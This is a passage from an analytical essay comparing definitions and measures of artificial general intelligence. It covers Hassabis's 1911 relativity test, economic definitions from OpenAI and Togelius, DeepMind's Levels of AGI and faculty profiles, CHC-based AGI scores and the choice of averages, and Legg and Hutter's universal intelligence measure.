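Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, uses "AGI" only for the higher grade. In an interview in Davos, he said it means a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, "And I mean all" (heise, *Google DeepMind CEO*). In September 2026, Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika of Google launched the DeepMind Institute with an essay that defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). As a director of the institute, Legg has therefore put his name to a higher definition of AGI than the one he uses in interviews.

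This makes it easy to misread their forecasts. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, which would be late 2028 or 2029. Legg's figures from December 2025 put full AGI, the same standard, between late 2030 and late 2033, so Hassabis was the more optimistic, though he had ten more months of evidence. Legg seems more optimistic if Hassabis's forecast is compared with Legg's favoured date for minimal AGI, which is before 2028.

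At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said, as translated in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis similarly asked whether AI, which can play the board game Go at world champion level, could have invented it.

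The test is precise about the person (Einstein), the task (general relativity) and the training (everything written by 1911). But it does not measure range, which Hassabis's definition requires, because it has only one task. As with chess, a system might master that task and still be unable to count lines in a diagram. Failure would be even less informative, since practically every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

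The test is also very hard to run fairly. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a model from English texts published between 1700 and 1913, a cutoff two years later than the one Hassabis proposed. After cleaning, they had about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is very little by modern standards, so they trained the model on the same text more than twice. It answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with about a fifth as many parameters, got 51%, and a small modern model got 77%. If a model struggles with school science, its failure to discover general relativity is not evidence about whether a better model could.

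More text would help, but it would also leak later knowledge into the training data. Libraries stamp old books and add catalogue notes, and scanning adds marks such as "Digitized by Google". To teach their model to follow instructions, Luo and colleagues built the answers from words in the historical documents, because answers written by a modern model would have brought in modern ideas. Another team's larger model, with 13 billion parameters, correctly named the American president of 1936 despite its 1930 cutoff. One leaked sentence about curved space would ruin the relativity test, and nobody could be sure of removing every such sentence from a collection large enough to train a first-rate model.

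Several teams have tried anyway and mostly failed, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Nature*. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on texts from before 1900 and described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein published in 1905, but it could not build on the suggestion. When Hla gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity, the model usually just imitated the language of old physics books.

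In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that better data would not be enough. Zahavy divides discovery into deduction (working out what follows from premises), induction (finding a rule that fits many cases) and abduction (inventing a new explanation). Einstein had very few observations that Newton's theory could not explain, so he had little basis for induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's premises from the theory itself. Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly have done the mathematics given Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it has no mechanism for arriving at them.

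An experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues supports part of this. They gave a model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from them, but it produced wrong laws of gravity, a different one for each system. The experiment tested only one model, though, and Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump is much broader. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than just searching by brute force, although it also drew on ideas already in the literature. General relativity needed a bigger jump, but the difference may be one of degree. New discoveries are also a better test than old ones, because their answers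 can't have leaked into the training data.

### OpenAI's choice of tasks

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI has to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so the tasks that count are the ones people pay for. This is a sensible choice for a company that sells AI, and nobody has to draw up a list of tasks. But it leaves out valuable unpaid work, such as looking after one's own child at home, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to using economic value to set research goals at all.

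As worded, the charter's definition also covers physical work. Nurses, builders, cooks and drivers do a large share of the work people pay for, so a system without a body might never do "most" of it. 凤凰网科技 avoids this problem by giving the definition as most economically valuable *cognitive* labour. Even so, Legg doubted in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's definition.

Togelius, a computer scientist who has written a short book on AGI, tries to give the economic definition its best form before attacking it. The system must do a large majority of economically important tasks, say 90%, leaving out those that need direct manipulation of the physical world. It must do them about as well as an average professional, at a competitive speed and cost, after "a simple prompt or a single example". This definition is much clearer than OpenAI's because it specifies which people the system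 is compared with, which tasks it must do, and how much training it gets.

Togelius still considers it "irredeemably broken", because technology changes which tasks are economically important. Monks copied books by hand, which took years of training, until printing presses replaced them. Typesetting was a trade until desktop publishing, and hardly anyone now earns a living by checking spelling. Togelius argues that, on a literal reading, we have already reached AGI several times.

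That goes too far, because no machine ever did 90% of the mental work of its day. A printing press could copy a book but not keep accounts or plead a case in court. The claim is only true if we add up many machines over many years. But the underlying problem is real, as a made-up example shows. Suppose people earn $60 billion a year from one kind of office work and $40 billion from another. An AI system takes over the first kind and does it for $3 billion. At the old prices, it does 60% of the work. At the new prices, it does $3 billion worth out of $43 billion, or about 7%. As the system gets better and cheaper, its work counts as less "economically valuable", so its own success could make it fail the definition.

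Togelius considers two ways of fixing this. One is to freeze the tasks at a date, such as January 2025. He accepts that this defines something, but finds it too short-lived for such a famous concept. The other is to include every task that becomes valuable in the future, which nobody could test without waiting for decades.

Freezing the date seems better than Togelius allows. Statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods, and having to replace the basket from time to time doesn't make the measure meaningless. "90% of the paid mental work of January 2025" would work well in a contract or a forecast, because the parties only need to agree about one event and don't need a concept that lasts for centuries.

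*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a 4gravitons post, also offers a good reply to the demand for future tasks, although it was responding to someone else, the philosopher Shannon Vallor. She had compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The post largely accepts that general intelligence is not a useful scientific concept, but argues that AGI makes sense as a product, much as a word processor does. Word processing is a collection of different tasks that no theory unites, yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and it completely changed office work. AGI would be a similar package with far more tasks, enough that hiring people for their intelligence no longer made economic sense.

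This explains why the printing press was not AGI. Copyists who lost their work could do other mental work that a press could not. After AGI in this sense, the same machine that displaced workers would already be cheaper than they are at other mental work too. New kinds of work appear all the time, so we could see within a few years whether employers gave them to people or to the machine.

The weak point of the reply is its assumption that intellectual tasks come in bundles, as they do in people. AI's uneven profile suggests that a machine may be able to do some tasks in a bundle but not others, so that a system takes over most mental work while people keep scattered tasks that pay quite well. The word-processor comparison allows for this, since offices still employ people to write. But then "enough tasks" has no precise boundary, and the definition describes a large economic change without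 a test for when it is complete.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly chose a definition of AGI that doesn't mention tasks. In December 2024 The Information reported that under an agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum that its earliest investors were entitled to. Accountants could check that figure more easily than most definitions of AGI can be checked, but it measures the success of a business rather than the abilities of a system. Legg's objection to a similar test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million, applies here too. A trading program might pass and be unable to do anything else, while many people could not pass. A very capable general system could also miss the profit threshold because competitors had driven prices down.

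Under the companies' new agreement of October 2025, a panel of independent experts has to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, so OpenAI's board is no longer the only judge. But the agreement does not specify which people, which tasks or how much training the term implies, and the experts would have to decide for themselves.

### A specialist that forgets overnight

Suppose an AI system outperforms specialists in law, medicine and software engineering, but each day forgets everything from the day before, including its clients, corrections and mistakes. This exaggerates the limits of current AI only a little. Hassabis says today's AI has a "goldfish brain", because whatever it finds on the Internet leaves the model unchanged and is gone after the session. *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its human baseline, identifies long-term memory storage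 as the main deficit of current models.

The table shows how each proposal fills in the blanks and whether the forgetful specialist would qualify.

| Proposal | Which people | Which tasks | How much training | Does the forgetful specialist qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum test of 2022 | Average worker | More than half of all jobs | A finite period for each job | Only if it may retrain every morning |
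| Baby AGI | Anyone in the human range | Novel problems | Not stated | Yes |
| Weak AGI | Average person | Reasoning | Not stated | Yes |
| Strong AGI (2025 proposal) | Average person | Everything done on a computer | Whatever is appropriate | No |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical people | Everything cognitive that they can do | Must be able to learn on the job | No |
| Legg's full AGI and Hassabis's AGI | The best in every field | Everything human minds can do | Not stated | No |
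| Hassabis's 1911 test | Einstein | General relativity | Everything known by 1911 | Possibly |
| OpenAI's charter | Not stated | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Depends on how much work needs memory |
| Togelius's economic definition | Average professional | 90% of important non-physical tasks | A prompt or one example | Probably not |
| Profit threshold | Nobody | Anything profitable | Any amount | Possibly |

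The forgetful specialist is clearly not a minimal AGI in Legg's sense, even though it is better than any human lawyer or doctor on a given day. Legg points out that we expect new employees to learn the job over time, not to know everything on arrival. The specialist lacks this typical human ability. It fails to be strong AGI in the 2025 sense for the same reason. An average person at a computer can learn a new program over a week or remember what a colleague wrote yesterday.

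This system could fail Hassabis's definition and still pass his test. It lacks a basic human ability, so it cannot have the full range. But Einstein needed years to reach general relativity because he worked at human speed. If the system could get there from the physics of 1911 in one long day, it would pass the test without needing to remember anything overnight.

The two economic definitions can disagree as well. Suppose 30% of valuable mental work depends on things a worker learned on earlier days. The specialist could still do the other 70%. That is "most" of the work, so it might meet OpenAI's definition if the charter's "work" means mental work, but Togelius requires 90%. Nobody seems to have measured the share, and it would depend on how employers organised the work. Hospital staff, for example, already write handover notes so that one shift can continue another's work.

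A harness could keep such notes for the machine too, saving a summary every evening and feeding it back the next morning. If the harness counts as part of the system, the system then has a kind of memory, and the case against calling it AGI is weaker. But notes carry facts better than skills. A lawyer who has dealt with the same difficult judge for ten years has learned more than would fit in a memo. Legg suggests storing new information in something like an episodic memory and gradually training it back into the model, which would change what the system can do as well as what it can look up.

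People can lose the same ability. Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but his scores on intelligence tests remained above average. People who met him could tell he was intelligent, but he could not have done a job that depended on remembering the previous day. "Weak AGI" in the 2025 sense is a good description of a machine with this memory problem. A hospital could safely use one to read individual X-rays if it was good enough at that, but would want a person to look after a patient who comes back every month.

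## Levels and ability profiles

Under most definitions, a system either is AGI or isn't. If a machine outperforms specialists during the day but forgets everything overnight, a hospital can't tell from either label what it can safely use the machine for. Some researchers would rather grade systems on a scale, or give each one a profile with a separate score for each ability.

### Levels of AGI

The best-known scale is "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. They compared nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

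1. A definition should depend on what a system can do and not on how it does it, so an AGI does not have to think like a person or be conscious.
2. It should cover both generality and performance level.
3. It should require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. The cognitive tasks should include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. A system should qualify if it could do the work, even if nobody has given it the work. The law might keep a machine out of a job that it can do perfectly well.
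5. The tests should resemble things people actually value, even when software can't mark them.
6. The definition should mark stages along the way, as the levels of driving automation do for cars, and not just a finishing line.

The scale has six levels, and each applies to narrow and general systems alike.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | People doing small jobs online for a program |
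| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be ASI) |

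"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Likewise, its chess is compared only with that of people who play, so it must know the rules to match the median. But the scale doesn't specify how skilled a person must be to count, and the median depends on that threshold. The median programming ability of everyone who has ever written a program is far below that of professional programmers.

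Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because they were still below the Competent level at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. The group thought Competent AGI best matched most earlier ideas of AGI, including Legg's. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that language models were already AGI fits the Emerging level, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional. People who argued in 2023 about whether AGI had arrived could therefore have been using definitions three levels apart.

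Todd's 2026 commentary *Do we already have AGI?* cites the paper's 2025 update as still rating AI Emerging rather than Competent. But the ratings in the update are dated September 2023, and it names the same chatbots, so it is not evidence about later models.

The paper also has a separate scale for autonomy. At level 0, people do everything. At levels 1 to 5, AI is a tool, a consultant that helps when someone asks, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and finally an agent that works alone. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower level. For example, a driving instructor may want the learner to steer even if the car can drive itself.

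OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes high autonomy in its definition of AGI. If a company required its best model to ask permission before every action, the model would arguably stop being AGI under the charter but keep its level on Morris and colleagues' scale. Rating ability and autonomy separately is useful for safety, because an unsupervised system of modest ability can do damage that a more capable one could not do if it needed approval for each action.

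### The missing tasks

A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks. They write that the share a system must pass will be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, without giving a figure. Suppose a system reaches the Competent standard on 130 of a test's 200 tasks, or 65%. It is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but still Emerging, like ChatGPT in 2023, if "most" means 90%. Replacing 50 of the tasks it fails with mathematics problems could also change the result.

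They left the tasks out deliberately, because they thought choosing them required more people and disciplines than one paper could include. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. This is reasonable, but until somebody builds one, people can use the levels to state opinions about AI systems but not to measure them. Two later proposals try to fill this gap with a list of abilities taken from the study of the human mind.

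### Ten abilities with ten points each

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that researchers who argue about general intelligence in machines have largely ignored the research on human intelligence tests. An exception is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors. It counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as good as those of a well-educated adult, and it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence to make this measurable.

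Psychologists built CHC theory with factor analysis. They gave many different tests to many people and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the 16 broad abilities in an older version of the theory with the ten in the AGI definition. Hendrycks and his co-authors dropped the physical and sensory abilities, such as touch, smell and control of the body, because they wanted to measure the mind and not sensors or limbs.

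Each of the ten remaining abilities is worth 10% of the total, split among smaller tests. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for understanding what other people know and believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation. The ten scores add up to an "AGI Score", and 100% counts as AGI.

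| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

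GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 12 of those points came from handling pictures and sound, including in working memory. Handling them is useful, but a blind or deaf person would not expect to become much more intelligent by gaining sight or hearing.

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. In the tests, a model has to do things such as recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, recall the ending of yesterday's draft of a novel, or produce a balance sheet in a format the user explained that week. On retrieval, the ability to access what a system already knows, both models earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency because they came up with ideas and words quickly, but none of the 4 points for accuracy because they made things up so often.

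In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) considered how hard each gap would be to close. Khoja also co-authored the paper that scored GPT-5. They expected ordinary engineering to fix the problems with vision, hearing, speed and hallucination. GPT-5 may have lost some of its reasoning marks because of poor visual perception, since the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when the puzzles were described in words. They thought only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough, about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

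These scores are now old. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores in November. GPT-5's reasoning score is an especially poor guide to current models. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, which resembles the adaptation item that GPT-5 failed. The best model scored 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026, and by late November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2%, according to *Tycho* (2026). Still, a model that could not store memories would have a total score of only 90, even if it were perfect at everything else.

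### Google DeepMind's profiles

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own list of abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Morris and Legg. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

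The proposed evaluation has three steps. Examiners first give the system many different tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it cannot have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of these adults the system beats at each faculty. The result is ten percentiles, one for each faculty, which are not combined into an overall score.

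Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties would match the capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. A system exactly at the median in all ten would equal or beat only one person in eleven in every faculty. They also describe a profile at the 99th percentile in all ten, which about one person in 100,000 would reach on the same assumptions.

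In another way, the new framework sets a lower bar than "Levels of AGI". A system that knows as much law as the average adult is at the 50th percentile in the new framework, but far below the 50th percentile of people skilled in law.

Nobody could apply the framework in full when it came out, because there were no good tests of learning, attention, metacognition or social cognition. The paper therefore shows profiles only for hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition on the website Kaggle to create the missing tests. The competition partly answers the objection that the levels came without tasks, but the new framework still leaves others to supply most of the tasks.

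The two lists of ten also differ on what counts as memory. If a model keeps notes in a file and reads them back the next day, *A Definition of AGI* treats this as a "capability contortion", the use of strength in one ability to cover a weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge only how well it keeps track of information over time. The same product could therefore be rated as having no long-term memory by one method and decent long-term memory by the other.

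Burnell and colleagues have the better approach here, as long as the tests last long enough. Hendrycks and colleagues object that such workarounds are expensive and fail on jobs that take weeks to learn. If so, a test that lasted several weeks would reveal the failure, and examiners would not need to look at the mechanism. But examiners would have to make sure they were testing the right thing. If a system can search the web during a history test, the test shows that it can search, and the human comparison group would need the web too.

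### Averaging uneven abilities

Anyone who wants one number from a profile has to decide how much a gap matters. Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 1 on the tenth. There are three standard ways to average ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀:

- The arithmetic mean is (*s*₁ + … + *s*₁₀) / 10.
- The geometric mean is (*s*₁ × … × *s*₁₀)^(1/10).
- The harmonic mean is 10 / (1/*s*₁ + … + 1/*s*₁₀).

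For this system they give 90.1, 63.1 and 9.2. The table shows what happens as the weak ability improves.

| Weakest ability (the other nine at 100) | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1 | 63.1 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 91.0 | 79.4 | 52.6 |
| 50 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 90.9 |

With an arithmetic mean, strengths fully make up for gaps, because a point gained in any ability raises the score by the same amount. This suits an employer who can give a person the part of the work that the system does badly.

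The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so doubling one score offsets halving another, and going from 1 to 2 raises the mean as much as going from 50 to 100. This suits a job that fails if any part fails. If the scores are success rates, the system has a 1% chance of getting through all ten parts, the same as a system with a 63.1% chance at each.

The harmonic mean is the right average when the scores measure speed. Suppose a job has ten equal parts, each needing a different ability, and each score is the number of parts the system could do in an hour using that ability. If nine scores are 100 and one is 1, the first nine parts take 0.09 hours in total and the last takes a whole hour. The system averages 9.2 parts per hour, which is the harmonic mean of the scores, and spends almost all its time on the part that needs its weak ability.

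So the best average depends on what someone wants the system to do, which no theory of intelligence can determine. The choice of average matters most when the weak ability is close to zero. Once that ability reaches 50, the three averages are within about four points of each other.

*A Definition of AGI* uses the arithmetic mean but acknowledges the main objection to it, that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. The paper therefore recommends publishing the profile along with the total. It also describes its equal weights as one choice among many.

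*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) goes further and argues that general intelligence requires competence in every essential ability. The three averages belong to one family, in which a number, *p*, sets how far strengths can make up for gaps. It is 1 for the arithmetic mean, 0 for the geometric and −1 for the harmonic. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This measure lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (its total in an earlier version of the paper) to 24%.

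The criticism of the arithmetic mean is fair, but the geometric and harmonic means proposed instead are zero whenever any score is zero, however good the rest are. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5's published scores a geometric mean of about 15. A floor of 1% would raise that mean to about 39, so the result depends heavily on the choice of a small number that nobody measured.

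The geometric mean also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. The older version of CHC theory has a single ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories. If the AGI definition had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on memory instead of having a zero, and the geometric mean of the nine abilities would have been about 54%. There are good reasons to separate storage from retrieval, though, and later versions of the theory do so. Dividing the abilities further lowers the mean. When Fourati takes a geometric mean of the five parts of reasoning, GPT-5's 70% falls to 19% with the original weights and to 5% without them.

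Fourati defends the 24% partly on the grounds that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles. Versions of the model scored 10% and 18% on that test. This is weak support. The puzzles do not test hearing, speed or long-term memory, so there is no particular reason the two figures should agree.

Some abilities on the list are also probably not essential. A person deaf from birth would lose most of the 10 points for auditory processing and 2 more for auditory working memory. Their total would be about the same as that of a machine that was perfect except for its amnesia, and a strict enough average would put both near zero. But deaf people have general intelligence and do almost every kind of mental work, while the machine could not keep most jobs. Equal weights and all three averages treat the two cases as the same, so somebody has to decide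 that memory matters more than hearing to tell them apart.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory but chooses very different weights, giving half the total weight to sensing and movement. A perfect mind without a body would score 100% under the first scheme and 50% under this one.

### Where weak and strong AGI would fall

On DeepMind's levels, weak AGI could begin at Emerging, which would include the chatbots of 2023, or at Competent. Strong AGI could begin at Expert or Exceptional, or at Competent if weak AGI means Emerging. The thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles are convenient round numbers, and nothing about the mind makes the 90th more important than the 85th. Only the top of the scale is a natural boundary, because no human performs better than a system at that level.

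The AGI Score's only named threshold is 100%, an obvious place to set strong AGI. This is demanding because it represents someone who has mastered everything on the test, not just someone with a degree. Khoja and Hiscott use 95% for their forecast. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When the magazine AI Frontiers reposted their essay, Khoja added that newer models had made the forecast seem more likely.

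A system can score 90% with one ability missing completely. At 95% it can lose at most 5 points in total, so every ability must be at least half complete. A high enough pass mark on an arithmetic mean therefore rules out large gaps without any special formula. This is a good reason to prefer 95% to 90%, but it doesn't show why the pass mark shouldn't be 96%.

Weak AGI could be defined as a score of at least 50%, in which case GPT-5 was weak AGI in 2025 and GPT-4 was not. If it instead means human level at everything except one or two abilities, GPT-5 was not close, because it had full marks only in mathematics and in reading and writing. Both definitions are fair readings of "general but limited", and we cannot use the scores to choose between them.

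CHC theory does not help, because it describes how people's abilities vary and does not specify a point at which general intelligence begins. IQ scores are relative, because test makers calculate them from the distribution of human results, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes. Even the best-known IQ cut-off, a score of about 70 for diagnosing intellectual disability, is a convention. Psychologists use it because it is two standard deviations below average, and they also check how well the person copes with daily life.

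Todd agrees that any cut-off on a continuous scale is arbitrary, but considers human level the natural place for one. Below that level, AI is a tool that makes workers more productive. An AI that could do nearly everything people do would be more like a large number of extra workers, and could make economic growth much faster.

This argument bases the threshold on consequences, as a psychologist does by asking how a person copes. Consequences are a better basis than a round percentile, but different consequences need different thresholds. A system that could automate AI research would change the world even if it was bad at music, and Todd would rather name such milestones individually.

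The lines on different scales also do not correspond. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the levels, the CHC scores and tests of learning measure three different quantities rather than one. A score of 95% on one does not convert into a level on another. Aguilera Briones used several definitions to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it beats well-educated adults at many tasks. The evidence, all from 2024 and 2025, met only the definition that counted task performance alone.

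*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) rejects thresholds and describes intelligence as a space in which a crow, a child and a language model occupy different regions. This is probably the most accurate picture, and it may be all a scientist needs. But people who sign a contract that depends on AGI have to set a threshold somewhere in that space.

### A theory about differences among people

A more basic objection to using CHC theory is that factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ from one another, and machines may differ from people in other ways. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) accepts that this research has helped explain people's test scores, but finds that it explains little about what sets human intelligence apart from a machine's.

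Factor analysis will not detect an ability that everyone in a sample has to about the same degree. Nearly every adult remembers having had a conversation yesterday, so a question about it would be useless for ranking them. Intelligence tests mostly ask people to remember things for minutes, which is why Henry Molaison could score above average after losing the ability to form lasting memories. Hendrycks and his co-authors found GPT-5's largest gap partly because they went beyond such tests and asked about yesterday and last week. There may be other abilities that all people share and no test includes.

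Another problem is that test questions often measure an ability indirectly. A child's vocabulary is a reasonable sign of intelligence because children who hear similar language differ in how much they learn from it. It would be absurd to give an English vocabulary test to a child who had heard only Spanish. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) uses this example to argue that human tests are unsuitable for machines. Developers decide what a model learns from, so a large vocabulary may show only that they gave it a lot of text. The test works in people because vocabulary correlates with learning ability, and training can break that correlation.

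This is a strong objection to calling a chatbot a genius because of its score on an IQ test. It is weaker against a profile, which measures memory with memory tasks and hearing with hearing tasks and does not use one to predict the other. But it still applies in part. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points for knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, the abilities that training data supplies most directly, and only 28 out of a possible 70 for the other seven abilities.

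The objection applies less to DeepMind's framework, because Burnell and colleagues also used experiments, brain scans and studies of patients. Studying a patient who has lost an ability can show its importance even if everyone else has it. Burnell and colleagues still started from people, and they think some human faculties probably won't matter for machines. For example, they leave speed out of their ten faculties and suggest reporting it separately, because it depends partly on hardware. *A Definition of AGI* gives speed a tenth of the total score, including a point for how quickly a system can draw circles with a mouse.

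A list of human abilities is therefore better at finding gaps than at proving that none remain. GPT-5's zero for memory showed a weakness that mattered to its users, whether or not CHC theory applies to machines. Todd doubts that a perfect score would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test, and a system could lack one that psychologists never thought to measure because they had never met a person without it.

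## Learning new skills as the test of generality

A gap in a system's abilities matters much less if the system can close it by itself. Nobody doubts the general intelligence of a nurse who has never used her new hospital's software, because she can learn it in a week or two. Some researchers would judge machines the same way. They think AGI is the ability to work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, so no list of existing skills can define it.

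Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future AGI, gives an informal version of this view in *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence*. Getting today's AI to drive a car takes dozens of experts and years of work, while a person can learn with some practice and basically the same brain people had 100,000 years ago. Byrnes would call a design AGI if copies of it could learn every job in the economy on their own, with no further work from developers. He finds the difference clearest in robotics, where a cheap robot can already do laundry and make coffee if a person operates it remotely, so the missing part is a mind that can learn the job.

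The driving comparison is a little unfair, as Byrnes accepts, because a teenager starts lessons with years of experience moving around in the world. Byrnes also expects AGI to be able to do what whole societies have done, such as inventing science from scratch. People can agree with him that AGI is about learning without requiring it to match whole societies.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to make the idea exact in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared many psychologists' definitions of intelligence and concluded that the common core was "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework, an agent repeatedly acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward each time. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent wins if it guesses the number of heads. Always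 guessing one head works well with fair coins, but a more intelligent agent would keep count and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, meaning whatever rule it uses to choose its next action from everything that has happened so far.
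- *μ* is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20.
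- Υ(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue would score very badly on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It collects a lot of reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter point out that it would score lower than a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, since that program can learn easy patterns in almost any environment.

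Nobody can compute this score exactly. To know *K*, we would have to find the shortest program that describes an environment and rule out every shorter one. Some of the shorter programs keep running without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. We can only approximate the score using a sample of environments, as Legg and Veness (2011) attempt in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

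The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter base them on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. They note that intelligence tests reward this too. After 2, 4, 6, 8 the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. It seems possible to agree that simple explanations are a good bet without agreeing that success in simple worlds should count for most of intelligence. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language alters *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a 20-bit change would alter a weight by a factor of about a million.

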